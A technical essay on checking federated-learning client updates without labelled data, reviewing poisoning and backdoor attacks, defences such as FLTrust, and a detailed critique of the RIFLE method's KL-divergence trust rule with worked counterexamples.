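# Checking federated learning updates without labelled data: agreement between client and server predictions as a sign of trust

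## Why a server may have to judge updates without labels

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held on many separate phones or in many separate organisations. These phones or organisations, called clients, keep their data and send changes to the model to a central server, which runs the training. Google has used the technique for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, where the training data are whatever people type.

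Under that arrangement, the server has no access to the data that produced the changes it receives. Some of those changes will be faulty, and a few may be hostile. The natural check is to test each change on labelled data, meaning examples with known answers. If the server has no reliable labelled data, it can still run models on unlabelled inputs and compare their predictions.

### One round of training

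Most later work builds on federated averaging, or FedAvg, the algorithm of McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and returns the new parameters. The server then takes a weighted average:

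w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is client k's parameters after local training, n_k is the number of training examples client k holds, and n is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. A client with 600 examples gets twice the weight of one with 300. The average becomes the next global model, and a new round begins.

Averaging parameters requires every client to train a model of the same shape, and the messages grow with the model. Clients can instead send predictions on shared inputs, which the system combines through knowledge distillation, training one model to reproduce the predictions of others. In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), an early version, clients with differently designed networks send their class scores on a public dataset, and each then trains towards the average. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues,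 2020) presents FedDF, which still collects parameters, but the server runs the client models on unlabelled or generated inputs and trains the global model to match their averaged outputs. *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* (Itahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2020) presents DS-FL, in which clients exchange predictions on an unlabelled open dataset and receive a sharpened average back. It cut communication by up to 99%.

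Whether clients send parameters or only predictions, the server can obtain many models' predictions on the same inputs. If it has a client's parameters, it can run the model itself on inputs it chooses, but if it receives only predictions, it has no guarantee that any model produced them.

### Faults, attacks and unusual honest clients

An update can be bad for many reasons other than malice. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) mentions faulty sensors and noisy connections, and software bugs do similar damage. A client that may send anything, through fault or malice, is called a Byzantine client. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a short proof that if the server simply takes a weighted average of the updates, a single such client can force the result to any value, provided it knows what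 the others are sending.

Suppose a server averages the changes to one parameter from ten equally weighted clients. Nine honest clients each send +0.2, a total of 1.8. An attacker who wants the average to be −1 sends −11.8, because (1.8 − 11.8) / 10 = −1. The attacker would not normally see the other nine updates, but late in training they change little between rounds, so recent global models give a fair estimate. A change of −11.8 among changes of +0.2 is easy to spot, but the more worrying attacks are less obvious.

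In label flipping, malicious clients train on deliberately wrong labels. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tests a version on handwritten digits that relabels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. In a backdoor attack, which is more selective, the attacker copies some training examples, adds a trigger such as a small pattern, gives the copies the label the attacker wants, and trains on the enlarged set. Some attackers then multiply the update by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute it. The resulting model can behave normally on every input that lacks the trigger, so testing it on ordinary inputs may not reveal the backdoor.

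Judging updates is harder because honest clients hold different data. McMahan and colleagues expected this, since the data on one person's phone do not represent the whole population. Such data are called non-IID, meaning not "independent and identically distributed". In label skew, the most studied case, clients hold different mixes of classes. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) gives an example from network security, in which a sensor on industrial control traffic may see mostly ransomware and backdoor attacks while a gateway sees mostly floods of junk traffic. Models trained at the two places will disagree even when both clients are honest.

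Benchmark datasets aren't divided among clients, so experimenters have to create the skew themselves. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from it, with a parameter α controlling how much the mixes differ. Every client gets the same mix when α is very large, and each client's data narrows to a single class as α approaches zero. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. Plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed setting, compared with about 86% for centralised training.

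Researchers describe the same α differently, so it is safer to go by the number than the description. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls α = 0.5 severe heterogeneity. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, Shrestha and Joshi (2026) call the same value moderate and use "severe" for α = 0.1.

### What a server can do with labels

Shrestha and Joshi give the server a validation set of 1,000 labelled images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each client in the round, the server applies that client's update alone to the current global model and measures the change in accuracy on those images. Shrestha and Joshi argue against rejecting every update that lowers accuracy, because an honest client with an unusual mix of classes can lower accuracy on its own and still improve the average. Instead, the server compares each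 client's effect with the median effect in the round and rejects only extreme cases, along with updates whose direction or size looks wrong.

In a test with 50 clients, a fifth of them flipping labels, the method rejected 95.82% of the malicious updates and kept 90.30% of the honest ones at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 the figures fell to 88.55% and 76.90%. Labels help a good deal here, but unusual honest clients are still not easy to tell from malicious ones.

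Other validation methods differ mainly in what they do with the score. Lakas and Ferrag measure how much each update reduces the server's validation loss and build each client's reputation over many rounds. They use the score only to choose participants, and they assume that all clients are honest. An earlier defence discards the clients with the highest validation loss, but Valadi and colleagues object that this requires the server to guess how many attackers there are. Their method, FedVal, changes the weight of each update instead.

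FLTrust needs labels too, but for training rather than testing. The server collects a small clean "root dataset", 100 examples by default, and in every round trains the current global model on it, just as a client would. This gives the server an update of its own, g₀. Each client's update gᵢ then receives a trust score:

trust score = max(0, cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀)

An update receives a trust score close to 1 if it points the same way as the server's update, g₀, and a score of 0 if it points the opposite way, which excludes it from the average. The server rescales the remaining updates to the length of g₀, so that sending a huge update gives a client no advantage, and then averages them, weighted by trust score.

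In a CIFAR-10 test with 20% malicious clients, an attack designed against robust averaging rules raised FedAvg's error rate from 0.16 to 0.81, but raised FLTrust's only from 0.18 to 0.20. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust on a sketch-recognition model that ten clients were fine-tuning, with a root set of 1,000 examples. With 30% of clients malicious, a backdoor worked on 21.9% of attacked inputs under FedAvg and 1.8% under FLTrust; with 50% malicious, the figures were 31.3% and 4.0%. When every client was malicious, FLTrust gave no protection, as expected, since it only reweights what clients send.

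### Why the labels may be missing or misleading

The case for using labels is strong when a small labelled set is enough and easy to get. Cao and colleagues point out that a company can pay people to label 100 digits, and Valadi and colleagues report substantial robustness from as few as ten validation examples per class. Perifanis and Pavlidis took their root set from data used in an earlier stage of central training, which many providers would still have.

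For some tasks, a server cannot easily get labelled data that resembles its clients' data. Li and Wang note that a typical US hospital may have only dozens of MRI images of a particular disease, and experts have to annotate them. On phones, the label often comes from what the user does, such as deleting a photo or typing the next word, and it stays on the phone with the rest of the data. Public data can be a poor substitute. McMahan and colleagues observe that people do not write text messages in the language of Wikipedia. Data also change over time, so a server that relies on last year's validation set may penalise the clients who have the newest data. In *RIFLE*, Arefijamal, Ahmadlou and colleagues (2026) give scarcity, age and mismatch as their reasons for a method without labels.

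Cao and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by drawing an increasing share of the root dataset from a single class. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under an attack tailored to FLTrust was 0.27 when 40% of the examples came from that class and 0.68 when 60% did. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing among the ten classes, even without an attacker. FLTrust can therefore tolerate a moderate imbalance, but using it with a severely imbalanced root dataset is worse than having no defence.

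Even a perfectly balanced root set can differ from every individual client's data. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), who propose a rival defence in *KeTS*, argue that FLTrust misjudges honest clients in highly non-IID settings for this reason. An unlabelled set is easier to get than a labelled one, but it can be just as unrepresentative.

A server could also avoid using data and compare the clients' parameters with one another, for example by taking the median of each parameter instead of the mean. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Cao and colleagues, the median had an error rate of 0.25 with no attack, which was worse than FedAvg, and 0.75 under the attack designed for this kind of rule. Comparing parameters is also impossible when clients send only predictions or use different architectures. Comparing predictions avoids that restriction because any two classifiers with the same classes can make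 predictions on the same input.

### Measuring disagreement between two models

A classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Logits of 5.2 and 3.0 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A method that compares logits can therefore detect an equal shift in every score, which a method that compares probabilities would miss.

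The most common distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same classes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose that a client's model gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the server's model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Then

KL(client‖server) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

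If the two models agreed exactly, every logarithm would be ln 1 and the sum would be zero. Swapping the roles gives 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311, so the order matters. The divergence also has no upper limit. If the server's model gave "cat" a probability of only 0.001, the first calculation would give about 5.9, 26 times as much. A server normally averages the divergence over many inputs, and a few confident disagreements can dominate that average.

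The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the divergence is still 0.226 if the image shows a dog and the client's model is wrong.

### Four choices and two error rates

Anyone who builds a trust score from such comparisons has to settle four things.

1. The probe inputs, which are the unlabelled inputs on which the models are to be compared. They may be public data, random noise or synthetic examples. On inputs far from anything in the training data, honest models may disagree for no useful reason.
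2. The reference prediction, against which the server compares each client. It may come from the server's own model, from the aggregate of all clients or from the other clients taken singly. If attackers have already influenced the reference, agreement with it is a bad sign.
3. The distance. KL divergence is one option. Another is to count how often two models put the same class first, which ignores how confident they are.
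4. The decision. The server can exclude clients with poor scores, or keep everyone and give some of them less weight.

In Shrestha and Joshi's experiment at α = 0.1, weighting client updates without excluding any clients reached 96.43% accuracy, slightly above the 95.25% reached when the server did both, even though weighting alone gave every malicious update some influence. An operator who cares mostly about accuracy might prefer weighting alone, but not one who needs to keep a known attacker out.

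All four choices require the server to obtain each client's parameters or predictions separately. Standard secure aggregation prevents this because it uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server.

Two error rates show how well a method works. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the final model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it is the share of inputs containing the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's label. The false rejection rate is the share of honest clients that the server flags as bad. Arefijamal and colleagues call it the probability of false positive validation, or PFPV, and write it as |H ∩ F| / |H|, where H is the set of honest clients and F is the set of flagged clients. If the server flags six of 40 honest clients, the rate is 15%, regardless of how many attackers it also catches.

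Each number is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A server that flags nobody has a false rejection rate of zero but lets every attacker through, while one that flags everybody blocks every attack but learns nothing. Experimenters can compute both numbers because they chose which clients would attack, but the operator of a real system does not know which clients belong in H. Some attackers want the model to fail in any way rather than give a particular wrong answer. For these attacks, Cao and colleagues report the error rate on ordinary test data instead.

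## RIFLE: comparing client and server predictions before and after aggregation

RIFLE is a federated learning system for networks of small connected devices, such as factory sensors, that are too slow to train a large model. Arefijamal and colleagues estimate that one of these devices would need 2,722 hours, or about 113 days, for one pass through the training data with VGG-19, an image classifier with 143.7 million parameters, but only 1.39 hours with a small network of 0.3 million parameters. In RIFLE, the devices train only the small network and send the server its predictions on shared inputs. The server, which has more computing power, uses those predictions to train the large model.

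This also cuts communication. Arefijamal and colleagues put the traffic at 3.5 MB per client per round, compared with 44 MB for sending the parameters of ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier than VGG-19. At 250 kilobits per second, a typical speed for the networks they have in mind, the transfer takes about two minutes instead of 23.

In RIFLE, the server learns from clients' predictions, which a malicious client can make up. RIFLE's two defences both use the KL divergence between a client's predictions and the server's. The server uses the size of the divergence to set the client's weight, and the change in divergence after aggregation to decide whether to flag the client as suspicious.

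### One round, step by step

Before the first round, the server trains a small model on a public dataset for several epochs, a step Arefijamal and colleagues call the warm-up. It then sends the model and the dataset to the clients.

In each round, every client trains on its private data, runs its updated model on the public inputs and sends the logits to the server. It can also send a gradient for the model's last layer, but none of the formulas that follow use it.

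The server converts the logits into probabilities and calculates how far each client is from the server's own predictions, on average, over the N public inputs:

KL_i = (1/N) Σ_x KL( P_i(x) ‖ P_S(x) )

Here P_i(x) is client i's set of probabilities for input x, and P_S(x) is the server's. The server turns this distance into a weight:

w_i = [1 / (1 + KL_i)] / Σ_j [1 / (1 + KL_j)]

Dividing by the sum over all clients makes the weights add up to 1. The server then averages the clients' probabilities using these weights, P_agg = Σ w_i · P_i, and the result serves as the teacher for the large model. The server trains that model to minimise

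loss = α · T² · KL( softmax(Z_G / T) ‖ P_agg ) + β · CE(Z_G, Y_pub)

The first term pulls the large model's predictions towards the teacher's. Z_G stands for the large model's logits, and T is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it is above 1. The second term is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier, between the large model's predictions and Y_pub, the labels of the public data. The constants α and β weight the two terms.

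Finally, the server calculates the KL change for each client:

ΔKL_i = KL_i(old) − KL_i(new)

If a client's divergence from the server falls from 0.8 before aggregation to 0.5 after, RIFLE records a change of +0.3 and treats the client as constructive. It treats a change of zero or less as evidence of an attack. The idea is that learning from a mostly honest group should bring the server closer to the honest clients but not to an attacker. Arefijamal and colleagues state that tampered logits will produce a change of zero or less, but they do not prove that the sign of the change separates good clients from bad ones.

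The RIFLE paper describes "old" and "new" in two ways. In one passage, the server compares predictions before and after aggregation, and in another it compares divergences across rounds. The difference matters because clients retrain between rounds. If the server holds a client's predictions fixed, the change in divergence shows how far the server's predictions have moved. Otherwise, a client can produce a positive change by moving its own predictions towards the server's, even if the server has learned nothing from it.

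In the published algorithm, the server calculates the KL change at the end of the round, after it has trained the large model on the client's predictions. Flagging a client can therefore help only in later rounds, and until then the weight is the only protection.

### How much influence a distant client keeps

The weight falls slowly as the KL divergence grows and never reaches zero. Before the server divides by the sum of the weights, a client whose predictions match the server's exactly has a weight of 1. A divergence of 1 halves the weight, and a divergence of 9 cuts it to a tenth.

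Suppose that 20 clients take part and four are malicious. Each honest client has a divergence of 0.25, which gives a weight of 0.8, and each attacker has a divergence of 1, which gives 0.5. The attackers' combined share is then

(4 × 0.5) / (16 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5) = 2 / 14.8 = 13.5%

With equal weights, the attackers' share would be 20%. For it to fall to 1%, their average divergence would have to be about 30, which would require the server to give some class a probability of around one in ten trillion on a typical input.

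A modest reduction may still be enough, because averaging probabilities limits each client's influence. A client's probabilities for an input add up to 1 however extreme its logits are, so attackers with 13.5% of the weight can add at most 0.135 to the teacher's probability for any class. If they put all their probability on the class that the honest clients rank second, they can change the teacher's top class only where the honest clients' average lead for their top class is below 2 / 12.8, or about 0.16. With equal weights, that threshold would be 4 / 16, or 0.25. RIFLE's weighting therefore gives the attackers fewer inputs to exploit, but even an unweighted average of probabilities prevents them from setting the result arbitrarily, which a single attacker can do when the server averages parameters.

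FLTrust also excluded no one in the sketch-recognition tests by Perifanis and Pavlidis, where all ten clients received a positive trust score in every round. Honest clients averaged between 0.38 and 0.43. Malicious clients averaged between 0.16 and 0.29, because most of their training data were clean. Their lower scores were still enough to stop most of the backdoor attacks. However, an FLTrust score can fall to zero, whereas a RIFLE client always keeps some weight.

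RIFLE's weight depends only on how much a client's predictions diverge from the server's, whatever the reason. An honest client with rare classes and an attacker get the same weight if both have a divergence of 1, although the honest client may have exactly the knowledge the server's model lacks. A client can get the highest possible weight by returning the server's own predictions, which give the server no new information.

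### What the experiments found

Arefijamal and colleagues tested RIFLE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They divided the data among clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5, which they call extreme, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. Some malicious clients trained on randomly flipped labels (data poisoning), while others tampered with what they sent (model poisoning).

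The comparison includes three earlier methods. FedBary, from *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), aims to judge how useful each client's data are. FedGA (Cong, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) aims to improve training on non-IID data, and PyramidFL (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) aims to speed up training by choosing clients carefully. The results under model poisoning were as follows.

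| Dataset | Method | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | RIFLE | 19% | 45% | 14 |
| | FedBary | 24% | 20% | 3 |
| | PyramidFL | 87% | 3% | 3 |
| | FedGA | 89% | 2% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | RIFLE | 16% | 78% | 6 |
| | FedBary | 21% | 60% | 2 |
| | PyramidFL | 87% | 13% | 2 |
| | FedGA | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| MNIST | RIFLE | 12% | 99% | 2 |
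| | FedBary | 14% | 89% | 1 |
| | PyramidFL | 80% | 58% | 1 |
| | FedGA | 83% | 58% | 1 |

RIFLE has the lowest attack success rate and the highest accuracy on every dataset. However, its attack success rate is only two to five points lower than FedBary's, and Arefijamal and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between seeds.

The lead in accuracy is much larger, but most of it may come from RIFLE having a better model before the attack. On CIFAR-100, Arefijamal and colleagues also report an accuracy of 53.5% for RIFLE in what appears to be a test without attackers, 25.2 points above the nearest rival. Under attack, RIFLE's accuracy was 8.5 points lower, at 45%, which was 25 points above FedBary's. FedBary started at 28.3% or lower, so it lost at most 8.3 points. RIFLE may still have lost a smaller share of its starting accuracy, 16% against as much as 29% for FedBary.

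The false rejection rates are harder to interpret because they differ between the paper's text and its bar chart. In the text, Arefijamal and colleagues report that RIFLE wrongly flags 7% of honest clients on CIFAR-100 and FedBary 23%. In the chart, the rates are 8% and 13%, which reduces RIFLE's advantage from 16 percentage points to 5. The text and chart also differ on RIFLE's rates for CIFAR-10 (5% or 7%) and MNIST (2% or 4%). The chart uses the name "RELIANT-FL" for the method, so it may date from an earlier version of the work.

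Arefijamal and colleagues present the false rejection rate as a new measure called PFPV, but it is the ordinary false positive rate. They do not report the share of malicious clients that the server flags, so readers cannot tell whether a rate of 7% comes from a server that finds nearly every attacker or from one that rarely flags anyone.

Arefijamal and colleagues write that RIFLE has the smallest gap between the accuracy the server measures and the global accuracy, but the last column of the table shows that it has the largest on all three datasets. A large gap means that the server's measurement is a poor estimate of how well its model works. Low accuracy explains some of the small gaps, since a model that is right only 2% of the time leaves little room for a large gap. It does not explain the result on CIFAR-10, where FedBary reached 60% accuracy with a gap of two points and RIFLE reached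 78% with a gap of six.

Arefijamal and colleagues report in the abstract that RIFLE reduces false positives by up to 87.5% and improves mitigation of poisoning attacks by 62.5%. Neither figure follows from any two rates they give for the same dataset.

It is also unclear what attack success means, because Arefijamal and colleagues do not define it. For FedGA and PyramidFL on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%, as if every wrong answer counted as a success. For FedGA on MNIST they add up to 141%, so the two numbers must come from different inputs or use a different definition.

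### The labels that remain

Arefijamal and colleagues describe RIFLE as label-free. Its check on clients uses no labels, but the large model's training loss includes the labels of the public data, so a server running RIFLE as published needs a labelled dataset.

A server that already has labelled public images could use them as FLTrust's root dataset or as a validation set, which weakens the case for RIFLE over methods that test updates on labelled data. Arefijamal and colleagues object that such data may be old or unlike the clients' data. That is a fair concern, but it also applies to training the large model on the same data. They did not compare RIFLE with a method that uses the labels to check clients.

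The labels also make it harder to say why RIFLE resists attacks. Clients cannot influence the second term of the loss, which uses the public labels and is weighted by β. If β is large compared with α, the large model learns mainly from these labels, and an attacker can do little harm whatever trust score it receives. If β is zero, the model learns only from the clients' predictions. Arefijamal and colleagues do not state the values of α and β they used.

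Arefijamal and colleagues also do not state which models the competing methods trained. RIFLE's final model may be a VGG-19 that has learned from public labels as well as from clients. If the other methods trained a small network without those labels, that alone could account for a large difference in accuracy. The researchers state a proposition that the large model generalises at least as well as the small one, but they do not prove it. Greater capacity does not guarantee this, especially when the server trains the large model on what they describe as a small public dataset.

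### Missing settings

Arefijamal and colleagues do not report how many clients took part or what share were malicious. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, an earlier study of how researchers test defences, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) found that researchers commonly set this share at 20%, and they used the same figure themselves. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) recommends a smaller share, such as 1% to 10%, as more realistic for deployed systems.

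If the server weights all clients equally, attackers who make up 5% of them can change the teacher's top class only where the honest clients' lead is below about 0.05. At 40%, they can change it wherever the lead is below about 0.67. An attack success rate of 19% would therefore be a disappointing result for a defence when 5% of clients are attackers, but an impressive one at 40%.

The false rejection rate also depends on the number of clients. With 20 honest clients, wrongly flagging one in a round gives a rate of 5% for that round. A rate of 2% must come from a larger group or from averaging over rounds or seeds, and Arefijamal and colleagues do not explain how they averaged.

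The flagging rule is incomplete. The formulas suggest a threshold of zero, but Arefijamal and colleagues write that "anomalous" shifts may also indicate an attack, without giving a limit. The algorithm updates a "trust history" at the end of each round, but there is no formula for it, and the client weights do not depend on it. It is unclear whether the server removes a flagged client, gives it less weight or only records the flag. The system diagram includes a "client quality filter", which also has no formula.

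Anyone trying to repeat the experiments would also have to guess the size of the public dataset, the source of its images and how long each client trained. The work was accepted at IEEE ICC, a communications conference that publishes short papers, which may explain some of the omissions. But readers cannot tell whether a KL change of, say, −0.01 was enough to count against a client.

### Simple attacks

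The attacker tampers with its logits either by adding random noise or by adding a constant γ to the logit of one chosen class. Arefijamal and colleagues do not report the amount of noise or the size of γ, although both determine how easy the attack is to notice.

Suppose the server's model gives a picture probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and an attacker's honestly trained model does the same. If the attacker adds 2.2 to the logit for "dog", it sends probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Its divergence from the server on that picture is 0.51, and a client with this average divergence has a weight of 0.66 before normalisation. If the attacker adds 10 instead, it sends a probability of almost 1 for "dog", but its divergence rises only to 2.3 and it keeps a weight of 0.30. The smaller change does less damage but is harder to distinguish from an honest client's disagreement with the server.

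Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% relied on attacks they consider simple, including random noise and label flipping. They recommend testing a defence against strong published attacks and against attacks tailored to it. Arefijamal and colleagues did neither, so their results do not show how RIFLE would perform against an adaptive attacker, who would choose predictions that do harm but still score well.

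RIFLE's evaluation avoids some of the other weaknesses that Khan and colleagues identify. About 30% of the papers they reviewed used only MNIST, where models tend to withstand attacks even without a good defence, and about half gave all clients similar data. RIFLE's tests include two harder datasets and label skew. But they cover only image classification, and the table contains no results for label flipping. The experiments also don't test backdoors, although the threat model includes them.

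### Rivals that are not defences

None of the three rival methods is designed to stop clients from sending manipulated updates. FedGA and PyramidFL fell to 2% or 3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%. We would expect roughly that from undefended training under a strong attack, so the comparison is weak evidence that RIFLE is a good defence.

PyramidFL ranks clients by a score that rises with their training loss and speed. This makes sense when every client is honest, because the model can learn more from data it handles badly. PyramidFL takes the idea from the selection method introduced in *Oort* (2020), which warns that corrupted clients may have a high loss because their data are noisy, or may report a high loss on purpose. Oort therefore caps the scores and stops choosing a client after a certain number of rounds. Without such precautions, a loss-based score could favour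 an attacker.

PyramidFL ranks clients using the training losses they report and the time they take. Arefijamal and colleagues wrongly say that it relies on accurate validation data held by the server. They also give it a false rejection rate of 14% on CIFAR-100 without explaining what counted as a rejection, although PyramidFL never classifies a client as malicious and leaves clients out only because others rank higher. Their reference list credits both PyramidFL and FedGA to people who did not write them, which is another reason to treat the comparison with caution.

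FedBary is closer to a defence. Before training, it compares clients' data using the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into another. Clients and the server exchange intermediate distributions, so they can calculate the distance without sharing raw data. If the server has no validation data, FedBary uses a kind of average of the clients' distributions as the reference. A client far from this average is likely to have irrelevant or noisy data.

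Li and colleagues assume that FedBary's clients are benign. In their tests, FedBary found every image to which they had added noise, but wrong labels barely changed the distance, and they describe its detection of mislabelled examples as relatively poor. FedBary also finishes before training begins, so a client with good data could pass the check and then send false logits in every round, which is the kind of attack the model-poisoning test covers. Arefijamal and colleagues do not explain how they adapted FedBary to that test, so it is hard to know what its attack success rate of 24% represents.

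A comparison with distillation alone would have been more useful. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* reports that systems in which clients share predictions are remarkably resilient to Byzantine clients even without a special defence. Some of RIFLE's resistance to attack may therefore come from averaging predictions, and some from the public labels. Arefijamal and colleagues do not report a test of the same system with equal weights and no flagging, which would have shown how much the KL divergence adds.

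## What the before-and-after rule measures: a calculation with ten clients

Arefijamal and colleagues claim that a malicious client gets a KL change of zero or less. Ten invented clients and one picture are enough to test this claim. The calculation below is not from the RIFLE paper, but it uses the paper's formulas for the client weights and the KL change.

The paper does not specify what "before" and "after" mean, so this calculation assumes that each client's predictions stay fixed during the round and that the large model learns to reproduce its teacher exactly. The server's new predictions are therefore the weighted average of the clients' predictions. The calculation leaves out the public labels because, if they dominated the training, the KL change would become a test on labelled data.

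With fixed predictions, part of the old divergence cancels against the same part of the new one, which leaves

ΔKL_i = Σ_y P_i(y) · ln( P_new(y) / P_old(y) )

P_old and P_new are the server's probabilities before and after the round. A class adds to the client's score if the server's probability for that class rose, and subtracts from the score if it fell. The client's own probabilities determine how much each class counts.

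### A server that is still learning

Suppose the picture shows a cat. The server gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. Each of nine honest clients gives 0.9 and 0.1, while an attacker gives 0.05 and 0.95. The attacker could produce these numbers by training honestly and then adding about 5.1 to its logit for "dog", which is one of the two attacks in the RIFLE paper.

The honest clients have a divergence of 0.116 from the server and the attacker has 0.963. RIFLE's formula turns these into weights of 0.896 and 0.509, so the attacker gets 5.9% of the total weight instead of 10%. The weighted average, and so the server's new prediction, is 0.849 for "cat" and 0.151 for "dog". The KL changes are

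- each honest client: 0.9 · ln(0.849/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.151/0.3) = +0.105
- the attacker: 0.05 · ln(0.849/0.7) + 0.95 · ln(0.151/0.3) = −0.646

The rule works here. The server has moved towards the nine clients who are right and away from the one who is lying.

Suppose the picture shows a dog. The nine clients have trained on many pictures of cats and none of dogs, and the tenth is an honest client with many pictures of dogs. If everyone sends the same probabilities as before, every figure in the calculation stays the same. RIFLE therefore flags the only client that is right, and the server becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

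No adjustment to the formula can fix this, because the server receives the same numbers whether the tenth client is an attacker or the only expert. The server would need other information to tell them apart, such as a label or reliable knowledge of which classes each client has seen.

Defences that compare parameters or gradients have the same trouble with honest minorities, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) and *ProDiGy* (2025) both note.

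Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how much accuracy attack-resistant rules lose when there are no attackers. They divided MNIST among 20 clients with different data and made some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, reached 89.90%, and taking the median of each parameter reached 80.36%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, models trained with such rules learned only the two or three most common digits. A method that limits how far each update can pull the average, without looking for a typical client, reached 98.78%. This is some reason to reduce an unusual client's influence rather than exclude the client.

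### A server that already agrees with the honest clients

Suppose the server in the cat example starts at 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the nine honest clients. We would expect this to be an easier case, since the server has a better model to judge the attacker by.

The attacker's divergence is now 1.994, and its share of the weight falls to 3.6%. That is still enough to lower the average from 0.900 to 0.870, and no other client offsets the drop. The KL change is +0.251 for the attacker and −0.004 for each honest client. RIFLE would flag all nine honest clients and classify the attacker as constructive.

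This does not depend on the particular numbers. Let S be the prediction shared by the server and the honest clients, P the attacker's different prediction, and w the attacker's share of the weight. After the round, the server is at (1 − w)S + wP. In *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove that KL divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that the divergence from a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the divergences from its parts. So

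KL( P ‖ (1 − w)S + wP ) ≤ (1 − w) · KL(P‖S) + w · KL(P‖P)

The last term is zero, because P does not diverge from itself. The attacker's divergence therefore falls by at least w · KL(P‖S), which is positive because RIFLE never reduces a weight to zero. An honest client's divergence starts at zero and must rise, because van Erven and Harremoës also show that KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Its KL change, measured as before minus after, must therefore be negative.

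In the example, the proof guarantees the attacker a change of at least 0.071, and the actual change is more than three times that. The result holds for any number of classes, and also when the server moves only part of the way towards the teacher, since that has the same effect as a smaller w.

In practice, the server is unlikely to agree exactly with every honest client, but it gets closer as training succeeds. It may also start fairly close on these inputs, because RIFLE's warm-up trains the server's small model on the same public dataset that RIFLE later uses to compare clients.

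### More than one dissenter

The rule can also fail while the server is still learning. If the server starts again at 0.7 and 0.3, and four of the ten clients send the attacker's prediction, the weighted average for "cat" is 0.666, slightly below where the server started. The four attackers get +0.099 and the six honest clients get −0.034.

With three attackers, the average would be 0.733 and the signs would be correct, with −0.110 for the attackers and +0.030 for the honest clients. RIFLE's weights help a little, because with equal weights three attackers would have been enough to reverse the signs. But attackers can still reverse the signs without a majority if they pull the average to their side of the server's old prediction.

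Attackers may not need to invent a prediction either. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a "mimic" attack, in which all the attackers copy one honest client and so give it too much influence. With five attackers among 25 clients holding different data, this reduced Krum's accuracy to 37.33%, compared with 92.73% for plain averaging. In the ten-client example, three attackers could copy an honest client with unusual data. The attackers and the client they copied would all get a positive KL change, and RIFLE would flag the other six of the seven honest clients (86%).

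### What the sign records

The sign of the KL change shows whether the server's predictions moved towards or away from a client's. It identifies honest clients only if the server was moving towards the correct predictions.

A client can fail even when it agrees with the majority. Suppose nine clients give "cat" a probability of 0.9, the tenth gives 0.75, and the server starts at 0.7. The server moves to 0.884, past the tenth client, whose KL change is −0.062. This client chose the right class and was closer to the majority than the server was at the start, but RIFLE would count its lower confidence against it.

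RIFLE's two scores can also contradict each other. A client that returns the server's old predictions gets the highest possible weight, but its KL change is negative whenever the server's predictions shift, because its divergence starts at zero and can only grow. That could help catch clients who copy the server to avoid work, but an honest client whose model matches the server's gets the same result.

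There is also a constraint on the changes as a group. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) gives a standard result called the compensation identity, and *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) rearranges it into a form that applies directly here:

Σ w_i · ΔKL_i = KL( P_agg ‖ P_old )

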